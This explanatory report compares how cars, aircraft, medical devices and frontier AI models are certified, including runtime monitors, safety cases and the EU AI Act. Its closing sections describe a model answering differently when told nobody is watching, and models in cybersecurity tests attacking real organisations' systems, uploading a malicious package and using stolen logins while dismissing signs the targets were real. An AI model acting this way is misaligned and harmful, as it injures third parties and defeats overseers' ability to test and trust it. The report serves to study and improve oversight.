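In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) built a monitor of this kind. Their framework, FAME (Formal Assurance and Monitoring Environment), turns a written safety rule into a small program that watches a model's inputs and outputs. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA on YOLOv4, a neural network that detects objects in camera images.

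The rule covered anything the network classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of the car. While the pedestrian stayed in that area, the network had to detect them with a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. Yang and Wang wrote the rule in a formal logic for signals that change over time, and a tool generated the monitor from it. The monitor used less than 0.1% as much processor time as the network.

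They ran 100 ordinary scenarios and 100 difficult ones with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians:

| Scenarios | Result |
|---|---|
| 100 difficult | The network failed the requirement in 31 without any warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%) |
| 100 ordinary | The monitor raised no false alarms |

In one failure the monitor caught, the car turned into low sun and the network lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor detected that the pedestrian it had been tracking had disappeared without leaving the area. In another, a mailbox hid part of a pedestrian and the confidence score dropped to 0.6 for three frames. The network never completely lost that pedestrian, so braking hard would probably have been an overreaction.

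Both missed failures occurred because the network confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and the rule did not cover wrong labels. Yang and Wang propose adding a rule that the network must not label a real pedestrian as a statue. That works in a simulator, which has a record of what each object really is, but on the road the monitor would first have to recognise the pedestrian itself.

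The results are promising for an experiment but far from what a certificate would require. With only 31 failures, the 95% range for the detection rate runs from about 79% to 99%. If a model made a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours and a monitor missed 6.5% of such errors, undetected errors would occur at a rate of 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 650 times the target of 10⁻⁸. The measured detection rate may also be too high, because Yang and Wang identified the network's failures with the same rule that the monitor enforces.

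For false alarms, they give a 95% range of 0% to 3.6% per ordinary scenario. The rule of three gives a similar upper limit of 3%; theirs is slightly higher because they calculated a two-sided range. Their range includes 1%, and few people would accept a car that made a needless emergency stop on one drive in a hundred. They report no false-alarm rate for the difficult scenarios, where false alarms seem most likely.

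Yang and Wang also suggest that a monitor developed to ASIL B could support an ASIL D function through ASIL decomposition. ISO 26262 allows this split only if the neural network also meets ASIL B.

### Where monitors stop working

A monitor needs a safe action to trigger when it detects a problem. A car in a city can usually stop, but an aircraft in flight cannot. Yang and Wang list two alternatives to stopping. The system can continue with reduced operation, for example at lower speed and with a longer following distance, or it can switch to a backup controller. If the backup has to fly the aircraft to a runway, there must be evidence that it can do so, and it has to be more complex than a program that only applies the brakes.

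Monitors also work only if someone can write down what counts as wrong. A minimum distance from an obstacle is easy to express as a rule. For software that checks code for security flaws, Yang and Wang suggest a second check for known dangerous patterns, which can catch familiar mistakes. But no short rule can establish that a program does what its user wanted, and the same is true of most answers from a general-purpose language model. This is one reason developers test those models for particular dangerous capabilities.

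In other cases, the rule is easy to write but the monitor cannot detect when it applies. Yang and Wang sketch a monitor for software that reads chest X-rays. If the image contains features of a nodule larger than 5 mm, the software must either report a high probability of cancer or pass the image to a second program. To apply this rule, the monitor has to find the nodule, which is what the neural network was trained to do. A simple monitor would miss many nodules, and a reliable one would probably be another learned model that needed the same evidence as the first.

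## How cars, aircraft and medical devices are approved

A government agency must approve an airliner's design before the aircraft can carry passengers. In the United States, the carmaker itself declares that a new model meets the federal rules, and the regulator may test the car, but only after it goes on sale. Medical devices fall between the two, because the amount of review depends on the risk to the patient. In each sector, the law determines who judges the failure calculations, test results and monitors, and how much of this evidence the maker must share.

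| Question | Cars in Europe | Cars in the US | Airliners | Medical devices in the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | A national approval authority | The carmaker | The aviation regulator, partly through the maker's own staff | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), except for most low-risk devices |
| When? | Before sale | Before sale, with government checks afterwards | Before entry into service | Before sale |
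| On what evidence? | Tests, documents and factory checks | The maker's own tests and analysis | Safety analysis, development records and flight tests | Risk analysis, software records and performance data |
| What is binding? | EU and UN regulations | Federal safety standards | Airworthiness regulations | Federal device law |
| What if the software changes? | The authority reviews changes that affect its approval | The maker decides, and must recall unsafe software | The change needs approval as a change to the design | A significant change needs a new review, unless an approved plan covers it |

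### Cars: approval before sale or recall after it

Carmakers mostly impose ISO 26262 on suppliers by contract, so it is not in the table's row on binding rules. A chipmaker without an ASIL assessment may lose an order, but it has not broken a law. The standard can still matter in court, where an injured person's lawyer may ask why a company ignored accepted industry practice.

Under European type approval, the carmaker applies to a national authority, such as Germany's KBA. A technical service, often a company such as TÜV SÜD, tests sample vehicles and parts. The authority checks that the factory can build every later car to the same design. Its approval is valid throughout the European Union. Many of the technical rules are UN regulations made under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The European Commission (2025) explains that EU law uses these regulations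 either as requirements or as alternatives to its own rules.

In the United States, carmakers certify each car themselves and bear the consequences if the certification is wrong. NHTSA, the road safety regulator, does not certify vehicles. According to its guidance, when a car has a safety defect or breaks a federal standard, the maker must notify the agency, owners and dealers, and provide a remedy.

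A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows the limits of this system for driving software. Another car threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit the pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged them about six metres as it pulled over. No federal standard covered the decision to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits within weeks, and Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, but these steps came only after the pedestrian had been badly hurt.

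The two systems also treat software updates differently. UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers to have an approved process for updates, and to return to the authority if an update affects something the vehicle's approval covers. In the United States, a carmaker can send out an update without prior approval, although federal law forbids it from knowingly disabling equipment that the safety standards require.

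Several US standards are still written as if every car had a human driver. NHTSA is revising its rules on lighting, windscreen wipers, defrosters and gear selection for cars without manual controls, and has exempted vehicles built by the robotaxi company Zoox (NHTSA, 2026). It proposed the new lighting rule on 23 October. Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026) describes provisions for optional cyan lamps that would show other road users that a car can drive itself.

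Rules on how autonomous cars drive are at an earlier stage. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was developing them. NHTSA plans to ask for public comments on how to assess driving skills with objective, repeatable tests. Federal law requires such tests, but they are better suited to measuring stopping distance than to judging a decision about whether to pull over.

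### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global rules for self-driving cars. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports two votes, one for each legal form of the rules. One form is a UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose members include the United States.

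The type-approval version is not yet in force. A notice of 30 July from the United Nations (2026) gives members six months to object to what will be UN Regulation No. 185. It becomes law when that period ends in late January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of about one month, but the treaty notice is more authoritative.

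The rules contain few pass-or-fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026), a record of the negotiations, says they rely more on a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after sale. The safety management system is how the company organises itself to find and control risks throughout a vehicle's life. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the January draft, says this system must undergo periodic independent audits, both internal and external.

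The safety case applies to the driving system itself. Suppose a company wants approval to run a driverless taxi in one city, at up to 60 km/h and never in snow. The company's main claim is that the taxi poses no unreasonable risk under those conditions. To support this, it might argue that the taxi detects pedestrians reliably, that a monitor catches most remaining errors, and that the taxi recognises snow and stops. Each argument needs evidence, such as track tests, simulations and the hardware failure analysis. The authority can ask for demonstrations or further tests, and it checks whether the simulator is accurate enough to rely on.

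This approach can cover a learned model, which no fixed list of tests could, but it leaves much to judgement. The January draft requires performance at least as good as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving, a European information service. The draft does not convert this into a crash rate. It also says the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", which describes the goal well but gives an assessor nothing to measure, so one authority might accept 10 million simulated miles while another might require real ones.

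These differences matter more under the 1958 agreement because one country's approval counts in the others. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether authorities that receive another country's approval would also have to meet the competence requirements. The British delegate replied that only the authority granting the approval would have to meet them. A country could therefore have to accept an approval that its own officials lack the expertise to check.

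The forum is writing guidance to make decisions more consistent. It was still restructuring the draft for a September meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the motoring federation FIA welcomes the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as validation of the technology.

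The vote does not change US law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country then starts its own process to adopt all or part of the text, and may notify the forum if it cannot do so. Sidley expects that the United States will almost certainly not adopt the regulation, but that companies may still use it as a benchmark. China told the forum that it is basing a more detailed national regulation on the draft.

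### Aircraft: from the effect of a failure to the software

Aviation regulators, chiefly the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), approve each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. The maker first classifies every failure by its worst effect. That classification sets both the acceptable probability of the failure and the assurance level of the software involved:

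| Worst effect | Assurance level | Acceptable probability per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: usually loss of the aircraft | A | 10⁻⁹ | 71 |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | B | 10⁻⁷ | 69 |
| Major: discomfort, possible injuries, much more work for the crew | C | 10⁻⁵ | 62 |
| Minor: slightly more work for the crew | D | 10⁻³ | 26 |
| No effect on safety | E | No limit | 0 |

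Aircraft assurance levels run in the opposite direction from ASILs, with A as the strictest. For catastrophic failures, the design must meet a probability limit and also ensure that no single fault can cause the failure, however unlikely that fault is.

DO-178C, published in 2011 by the US standards body RTCA, is the usual way to show that software is good enough for its level. Like IEC 61508, it prescribes methods for software and does not require a failure rate. Its objectives cover planning, requirements, reviews, testing and control of changes. At level A, 71 objectives apply, and someone other than the developer must check 30 of them.

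Regulators accept DO-178C as one way to comply with the law, but an applicant may propose another. The FAA treats many industry standards this way. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that in November 2026 the agency accepted a specification for small aircraft as a way to meet 65 sections of its rules, but kept its use voluntary. Most companies follow the accepted method because they would have to persuade the regulator that their own was as good.

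Learned models fit DO-178C as badly as they fit IEC 61508, because both standards expect engineers to trace each requirement to the code that meets it. In a neural network that must warn the crew if an aircraft is about to land on a taxiway instead of the runway, for example, engineers cannot point to a requirement that explains why one weight is 0.037 and not 0.041.

Tracing must also work backwards, from code to requirement. If a reviewer finds code that serves no requirement, the developers must remove or justify it, because it might do something nobody intended. With a neural network, nobody can tell which weights serve the requirement and which encode an incidental feature of the training images, such as the colour of the grass beside most runways. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that, as well as achieving high accuracy,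 developers must establish the model's limits and show that conditions outside its training data do not create unacceptable risks.

Since 2019, a joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been drafting a process for learned models, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Engineers would trace requirements to the operating conditions, then to the data, and then to the trained model, instead of to lines of code. They would then check that the version running on the aircraft's computer reproduces the model they tested. The first edition covers only models trained on labelled data and frozen before flight. Publication has slipped several times, so applicants may need to check its status with both bodies. Regulators would still have to accept the published text as a means of compliance.

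EASA is also writing its own rules. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, it published its first proposal in November 2025, covering systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. A concept paper from June 2026 also covers advanced automation and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Because a concept paper is not a rule, a company that wants to certify a learned model for a critical function must still negotiate the method with the regulator.

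### Medical devices and changes approved in advance

Medical device makers usually work with ISO 14971, a risk management standard that defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The maker sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, estimates each risk and reduces those that are too high. It tries safer design first, then protective measures, then warnings. The work continues after sale, when complaints and incidents can show that an estimate was wrong.

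IEC 62304 covers the development and maintenance of medical device software, which it divides into three classes. A failure of class C software could lead to death or serious injury, and a failure of class B software to a lesser injury. Class A software cannot contribute to an unacceptable risk. Developers assume that the software will fail when they choose its class, so they don't have to prove a very low failure rate. However, the standard also sets no numerical target for a learned model, so the maker has to set one and defend it.

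The FDA requires neither standard by name, but it recognises both, so makers can cite them in their applications. The FDA is also recognising newer documents on AI. AAMI (2026), a US standards body for medical equipment, announced in March that the FDA had recognised its guidance on cybersecurity for devices that use machine learning.

Until recently, a company that retrained the model in a medical device might have had to apply to the FDA again each time. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test each one, and how they will affect the device's benefits and risks. If the company follows the plan, it can make those changes without a new application.

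In a hypothetical example, software examines brain scans of adults and moves those with suspected bleeding to the top of the radiologist's list. A radiologist still reads every scan. The approved plan lets the maker retrain the model on new scans from the same types of scanner. The maker must test each new version on a reserved set of scans containing 300 bleeds. The lower end of the standard two-sided 95% confidence interval for the share of bleeds detected must be at least 88%, and the new version must raise no more false alarms than the plan allows.

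The maker retrains the model on 20,000 additional scans, and the new version finds 282 of the 300 bleeds, or 94%. The 95% interval starts at about 90.7%, so the maker can release the update if the false alarms are also within the limit. A version that found 273, or 91%, would fail because its interval starts at 87.2%. The regulator approves the procedure and the pass mark in advance, but each retrained version must still meet that mark before release.

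The maker then proposes that radiologists stop reading scans in which the software finds no bleeding. This is outside the plan even if the model file doesn't change. Before, a missed bleed meant a patient waited longer for a radiologist, but under the proposal it could mean no one looks at the scan. This would change the software's intended use, so the maker needs a new FDA review. Attestation would not reveal the change, because the file would still have the approved hash.

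Under plans like this, a maker that tests enough models may get an inadequate one through by chance. A model that really detects only 88% of bleeds has about a 2% chance of passing the test. If the maker trained ten such models and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be about one in six. The plan should therefore limit how often the maker can use the same test set and require the maker to record failed attempts.

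### How the EU AI Act connects to product law

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for "high-risk" AI to some of these approval systems. The requirements cover risk management, data, records, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. The high-risk category includes any AI system that is a product, or a product's safety component, under a law listed in Annex I of the act, if that law requires a third party to assess the product.

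How they apply depends on which half of Annex I contains the product's law. Suppose a supplier sells the same person-detecting network for a surgical robot, a factory robot and a car:

- Medical devices are in Section A, so the requirements apply directly to the surgical robot. The outside body that assesses it under medical device law checks them in the same procedure.
- Cars and aircraft are in Section B, so the requirements do not apply directly. The European Commission must take them into account when it writes new rules under vehicle and aviation law.
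- Machinery moved from Section A to Section B in 2026, so the factory robot is now in the same position as the car.

The European Union made the machinery change in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a guide to its less-noticed articles, quotes the stated reason, that applying both laws to machines might create overlaps. The French occupational-safety body Eurogip says the change removes the AI Act's technical obligations for machinery. A robot maker has one fewer law to follow, but the supplier must now support three products under three sets of rules.

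The omnibus also postponed the high-risk requirements, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The requirements will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts. Systems that are high-risk because of how people use them, for example in recruitment or credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027.

Harmonised standards are meant to turn these general requirements into specifications engineers can follow. European standards bodies write them at the Commission's request. Using them is voluntary, but once a standard is listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a product conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A manufacturer who uses another method has to prove that the product meets the requirements as written in the law.

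Most of these standards do not exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. That first standard covers how a company works, so it does not specify how accurate a particular model must be.

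Legal 500 notes that the new dates are fixed, whether or not the standards are ready. If the standards are late again, makers will have to comply without them. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards. This gives makers a reason to launch before August 2028 and to keep later changes small. The act also has an equivalent of the FDA's plan. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that the maker set out in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

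### When certification failed

The limits of management-system certification became clear in 2010, when French authorities found that Poly Implant Prothèse had been filling breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved gel. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had audited the company's quality system for years, but the company knew when the auditors were coming and hid the evidence. The EU's highest court ruled in 2017 that certifiers had no general duty to test the implants or make surprise visits, although they had to act on signs of a problem. EU law now requires an unannounced audit at least once every five years.

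Safety cases have failed too. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had been finished shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A safety case for a driverless car could fail in the same way if the people writing it collect evidence for a conclusion they already believe and the authority does not challenge it.

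The most thoroughly investigated failure is that of the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading, and software called MCAS responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

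Boeing could make MCAS depend on a single sensor because it had rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as major, assuming that pilots would quickly recognise and correct it. A catastrophic rating would have ruled this out. The assumption had the same role as controllability in ISO 26262, where a driver's expected reaction lowers the required safety level. The US House transport committee's final report (2020) found that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, when FAA guidance assumed about four, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the FAA about this test.

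Boeing also made MCAS more powerful after the first safety analysis. The system could originally move the horizontal tail by 0.6 degrees at a time, but Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees after flight tests. In October 2019, an international panel of aviation regulators reported that Boeing had spread its description of MCAS across several certification documents instead of presenting it as one complete function. FAA staff did not know enough about the system to assess it independently.

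Boeing employees did much of the review. US law lets the FAA authorise a company's own engineers to check designs on its behalf, because the agency lacks the staff and some of the expertise to do all the checks itself. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2020 that the FAA had initially delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the employees in this role who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. The House committee also found cases in which such employees knew of a problem and did not tell the FAA.

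An FAA engineer with the same incomplete documents might have reached the same conclusion, so delegation alone does not explain the crashes. But the delegated reviewers were best placed to notice what was missing, and they worked for the company that would pay for a delay.

The FAA let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. In December 2020, Congress changed the approval process. Manufacturers must disclose systems that move the flight controls without direct pilot input. The FAA must approve each of their employees who acts on its behalf, and supervisors who interfere with that work face penalties. For new and critical design features, the FAA must review the assumptions about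 how pilots will react before it delegates the decision.

Congress let the FAA keep delegating certification work to manufacturers, and the division of work between them has continued to shift. In 2019, the FAA took over the final check of each new 737 MAX before delivery. In January 2024, a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because factory workers had not reinstalled four bolts, a fault that approving the design could not have prevented. The FAA then limited production and sent more inspectors to the factory. In September 2025, it let Boeing carry out some of the final checks again.

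## How oversight of frontier AI differs

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. Their uses are not fixed in advance. In the United States and the European Union, a company can release such a model without a regulator's approval, and nothing like an aircraft's type certificate exists. Instead, developers work under a mix of their own rules, reporting laws, voluntary tests and private audits.

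### What exists at the end of 2026

| Arrangement | What it covers | Who checks | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety frameworks | Dangerous capabilities and safeguards | The developer, sometimes with outside testers | Yes, if the company keeps to its own rules |
| White House accord | Whether a company's controls work | Internal team, outside auditor, board committee | No legal power |
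| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment, safeguards, serious incidents | The developer, outside evaluators, the EU's AI Office | Not in advance, but the EU can restrict or recall a model |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework, model reports, incidents | State officials, from what companies report | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | A new state office | No |
| Government testing institutes | Capabilities and safeguards of selected models | British and US government staff | No |
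| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | How an organisation manages AI | A certification body | No |
| Private audits | Whatever the contract says | Outside specialists | Only if the company agrees |

A frontier safety framework is a developer's own published rules for testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to them. Sixteen developers promised to publish one after government summits in Britain and South Korea. Most frameworks set capability thresholds for a few risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and a model that crosses a threshold needs stronger safeguards. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Oxford University, notes that Meta ties its thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it.

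The company that wants to sell a frontier model also runs the tests, interprets the results and can rewrite the rules under which it would stop a release. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for instance, allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed a voluntary accord that adds more checks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists four layers: technical controls, an internal team that tests them, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. Two companies could therefore both report successful audits after being examined in very different ways.

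The EU has the strongest legal powers. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that, under the AI Act, officials presume a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that it has done so. The code, published in July 2025, requires signatories to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for independent outside evaluation in most cases and a report to the AI Office by the time of release. The office does not approve the report, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover and require them to restrict or withdraw a model. The EU's approach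 resembles American car recalls more than European type approval.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers to follow safety frameworks that they write themselves if they have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with over 10²⁶ operations. These developers must also publish the framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law sets no capability threshold of its own, so a company can comply by following a weak framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any of these developers.

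New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator. The legislature's original bill would have banned the release of models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor and legislators replaced that ban with duties closer to California's.

Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models before release, with the developers' cooperation. A US executive order of June 2026 left this testing voluntary and did not require approval before release, according to 杨's Chinese-language article *Anthropic CEO：政府应有权阻止、限制高风险新AI模型的部署*.

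ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard for AI, similar to ISO 9001. Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, announced in January 2025 that it had been certified. Like other management-system certificates, this one does not cover the behaviour of any particular product.

Private audits can go much deeper. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an agreement that gives the evaluation organisation METR access to internal records and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement covers one investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can publish findings that damage Anthropic, but it has no standard for certifying a model and no authority to block a model's release.

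### Capability thresholds and risk

Ziosi and colleagues compared the 2025 frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with general risk management standards and with ISO 14971, the medical device standard. The main differences are in how each side defines a risk and decides that it is low enough:

| Question | Risk management standards | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|
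| Where does the analysis start? | With the intended use and its surroundings | With what the model can do |
| Which risks count? | Those that a structured search finds | Mostly a list chosen in advance |
| What is the limit? | A combination of likelihood and severity | Mostly a capability described in words |
| Why that limit? | The organisation sets out its criteria | Few companies give explicit reasons |
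| What about the risk that remains? | The organisation judges it and adds measures if necessary | Some companies assess it |

The false emergency stop's ASIL D rating was based on a particular speed, gap and driver. A frontier model has no such defined context to start from. Ziosi and colleagues suggest that developers could still define the context when they use a model inside their own company, and monitor how customers use it after release.

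Aviation sets a numerical limit on catastrophic failures, but most frameworks describe a situation to avoid, such as a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. To turn this into a risk, engineers would need something like the following estimate of extra incidents per year:

R = N × a × s × Δp

N is the number of users, a is the share who attempt the harmful act in a year, s is the chance that the model's safeguards fail to stop them, and Δp is how much the model raises their chance of success. Suppose there are 100 million users and one in 10 million makes an attempt, which gives 10 attempts a year. If the safeguards fail one time in ten and the model raises the chance of success by two percentage points, R is 10 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.02 extra incidents a year, or one in 50 years.

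Capability tests mainly provide evidence about Δp, and attacks by friendly testers provide some evidence about s. The share of users who would make an attempt is largely a guess. The factors can also change suddenly. If someone publishes a reliable way around the safeguards, s rises to nearly 1 and the estimate becomes one incident in five years, even though the model's capabilities have not changed. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why crossing a threshold is different from reaching an unacceptable risk. Ziosi and colleagues also find it unclear whether the same tier means the same risk in different fields, so a company's fourth level for weapons may not carry the same risk as its fourth level for AI research.

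Few companies explain why they put a threshold where they did. Anthropic is among the most explicit. It modelled its safety levels loosely on the US government's levels for handling dangerous germs, but this explains the scheme's structure more than where each threshold sits.

The choice of baseline matters too. OpenAI considers "marginal risk", the risk a model adds to what people could already do. If five companies in turn each release a model that raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the previous one, no single model adds much, but together they raise it by five points. OpenAI's framework also covers only risks that can be measured, which keeps the tests practical but could exclude a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure.

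In functional safety, the integrity level determines how independent the checking must be, but under the frontier AI frameworks, companies decide when to consult outsiders and how much to show them. Companies also differ in how they treat residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place. Meta assesses it before deciding on a release, and Microsoft asks whether a model's benefits outweigh it. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that every developer report how well its safeguards work and how it weighs the residual risk.

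### What the frameworks add

The frameworks are better than the older standards in some ways. They name particular dangers, tests and the decisions that follow from them, whereas ISO 31000, the general standard for risk management, is abstract because it applies to any organisation.

Several frameworks use a quick test to trigger a longer one. Microsoft looks for early signs of a dangerous capability and starts a deeper assessment if it finds them. Ziosi and colleagues rarely found such triggers in general standards. Google gives its models extra tools and supporting software during tests, because customers will do the same and a model tested without them may look less capable than the finished product.

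Frameworks also cover outside stress tests, incident reports, filters against misuse, and staged release, in which a small group gets the model first. ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, contains few of these measures. Developers can update a framework within weeks, whereas ISO normally reviews a standard every five years. A company can therefore tighten its rules soon after an incident or loosen them just before a launch, so outsiders need to see each change and the reason for it.

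### Differences that more experience will not remove

Even mature standards would have to deal with a product with no fixed function. In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare capability tests with developing a safety element out of context. They found that approach difficult even for an electric motor, which carmakers might install at each wheel, at the rear wheels only, or in several other arrangements. A motor supplier can at least list those arrangements, whereas the developer of a language model would have to anticipate everything a person might ask it to do.

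Some users also try to make the model fail. Cosmic rays cause faults in chips at random, but an attacker can study a model's safeguards and keep trying. If a request has a 1% chance of getting past them and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. McDermid and colleagues contrast the success rates of such attacks, sometimes tens of percent, with traditional targets of at most one unsafe failure per million operations. They add that how much this gap matters depends on what the model is used for, which the frameworks mostly leave out.

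Models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise official emissions tests and switch to cleaner settings, but a learned model can acquire such behaviour without anyone intending it. When Anthropic questioned its Claude Mythos 5 model about a security incident, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if the questioners said that no outside observer would see its answers. Testers therefore have to ask whether a model would give the same reassuring answer in other circumstances.

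Finally, the harm can extend well beyond one product. Unlike a carmaker with a faulty brake, a developer cannot recall a model after people have downloaded its weights. One model may also serve thousands of products, so a single weakness can cause failures in all of them.

Other differences exist because the field is young. Companies use different thresholds for the same danger, but they could agree on common measures, as carmakers did with severity and exposure. Accreditation bodies could check evaluators' competence once there is a recognised method to check them against. Short release cycles are partly a commercial choice, and developers or legislators could lengthen them. These changes would let a buyer or regulator compare two developers' evidence, though they would not make a model's uses predictable.

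### When a test environment was not isolated

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find a piece of secret information on a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

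In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model used login details from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped when it realised that its environment was real. Anthropic thinks this was partly luck, because the model usually continued when researchers reran the episode.

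In July, Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September it had concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way, dismissing evidence that the targets were real, and had pursued the task recklessly. Anthropic said its July review covered 141,006 runs. TechSpot counts six runs among the three incidents the review found, or about one run in 23,500.

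When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%. The difference between one in 23,500 and 80% shows that a failure rate means little without a description of the conditions. By the rule of three, testers would need about 70,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing a failure that occurs once in 23,500, but they would need only a few if they knew which situation to create.

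The tests deliberately ran without the models' usual cybersecurity safeguards, which made isolation the main protection for everyone else. In functional safety, this would count as an assumption of use. A check of such assumptions could have covered several conditions:

| Condition | How to check it | Likely effect here |
|---|---|---|
| The test cannot reach the internet | Confirm before and during the run that outside connections fail | Would have caught the misconfiguration |
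| The instructions say which systems are allowed | Review them before the run | Would have shown that all four sets of instructions omitted this |
| Someone can stop a run that leaves the test | Stage a harmless violation and see whether the monitor reacts | Could have limited the damage |
| One named party is responsible for isolation | Compare the developer's and the partner's duties | Could have exposed a gap between them |

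Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the partner's environment had been isolated as intended. The missing connection check resembles the unconnected alarm wire in the braking example. Aircraft makers face a comparable rule, under which even a prototype needs special FAA permission before a test flight.

The check would not have corrected the models. Clearer limits might have helped with Opus 4.7, which attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 mostly kept attacking when the researchers made its surroundings look more real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

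A test by Britain's AI Security Institute shows the limits of isolation more directly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and that the model took unauthorised actions online. A check that the connection worked as planned would have passed despite those actions.

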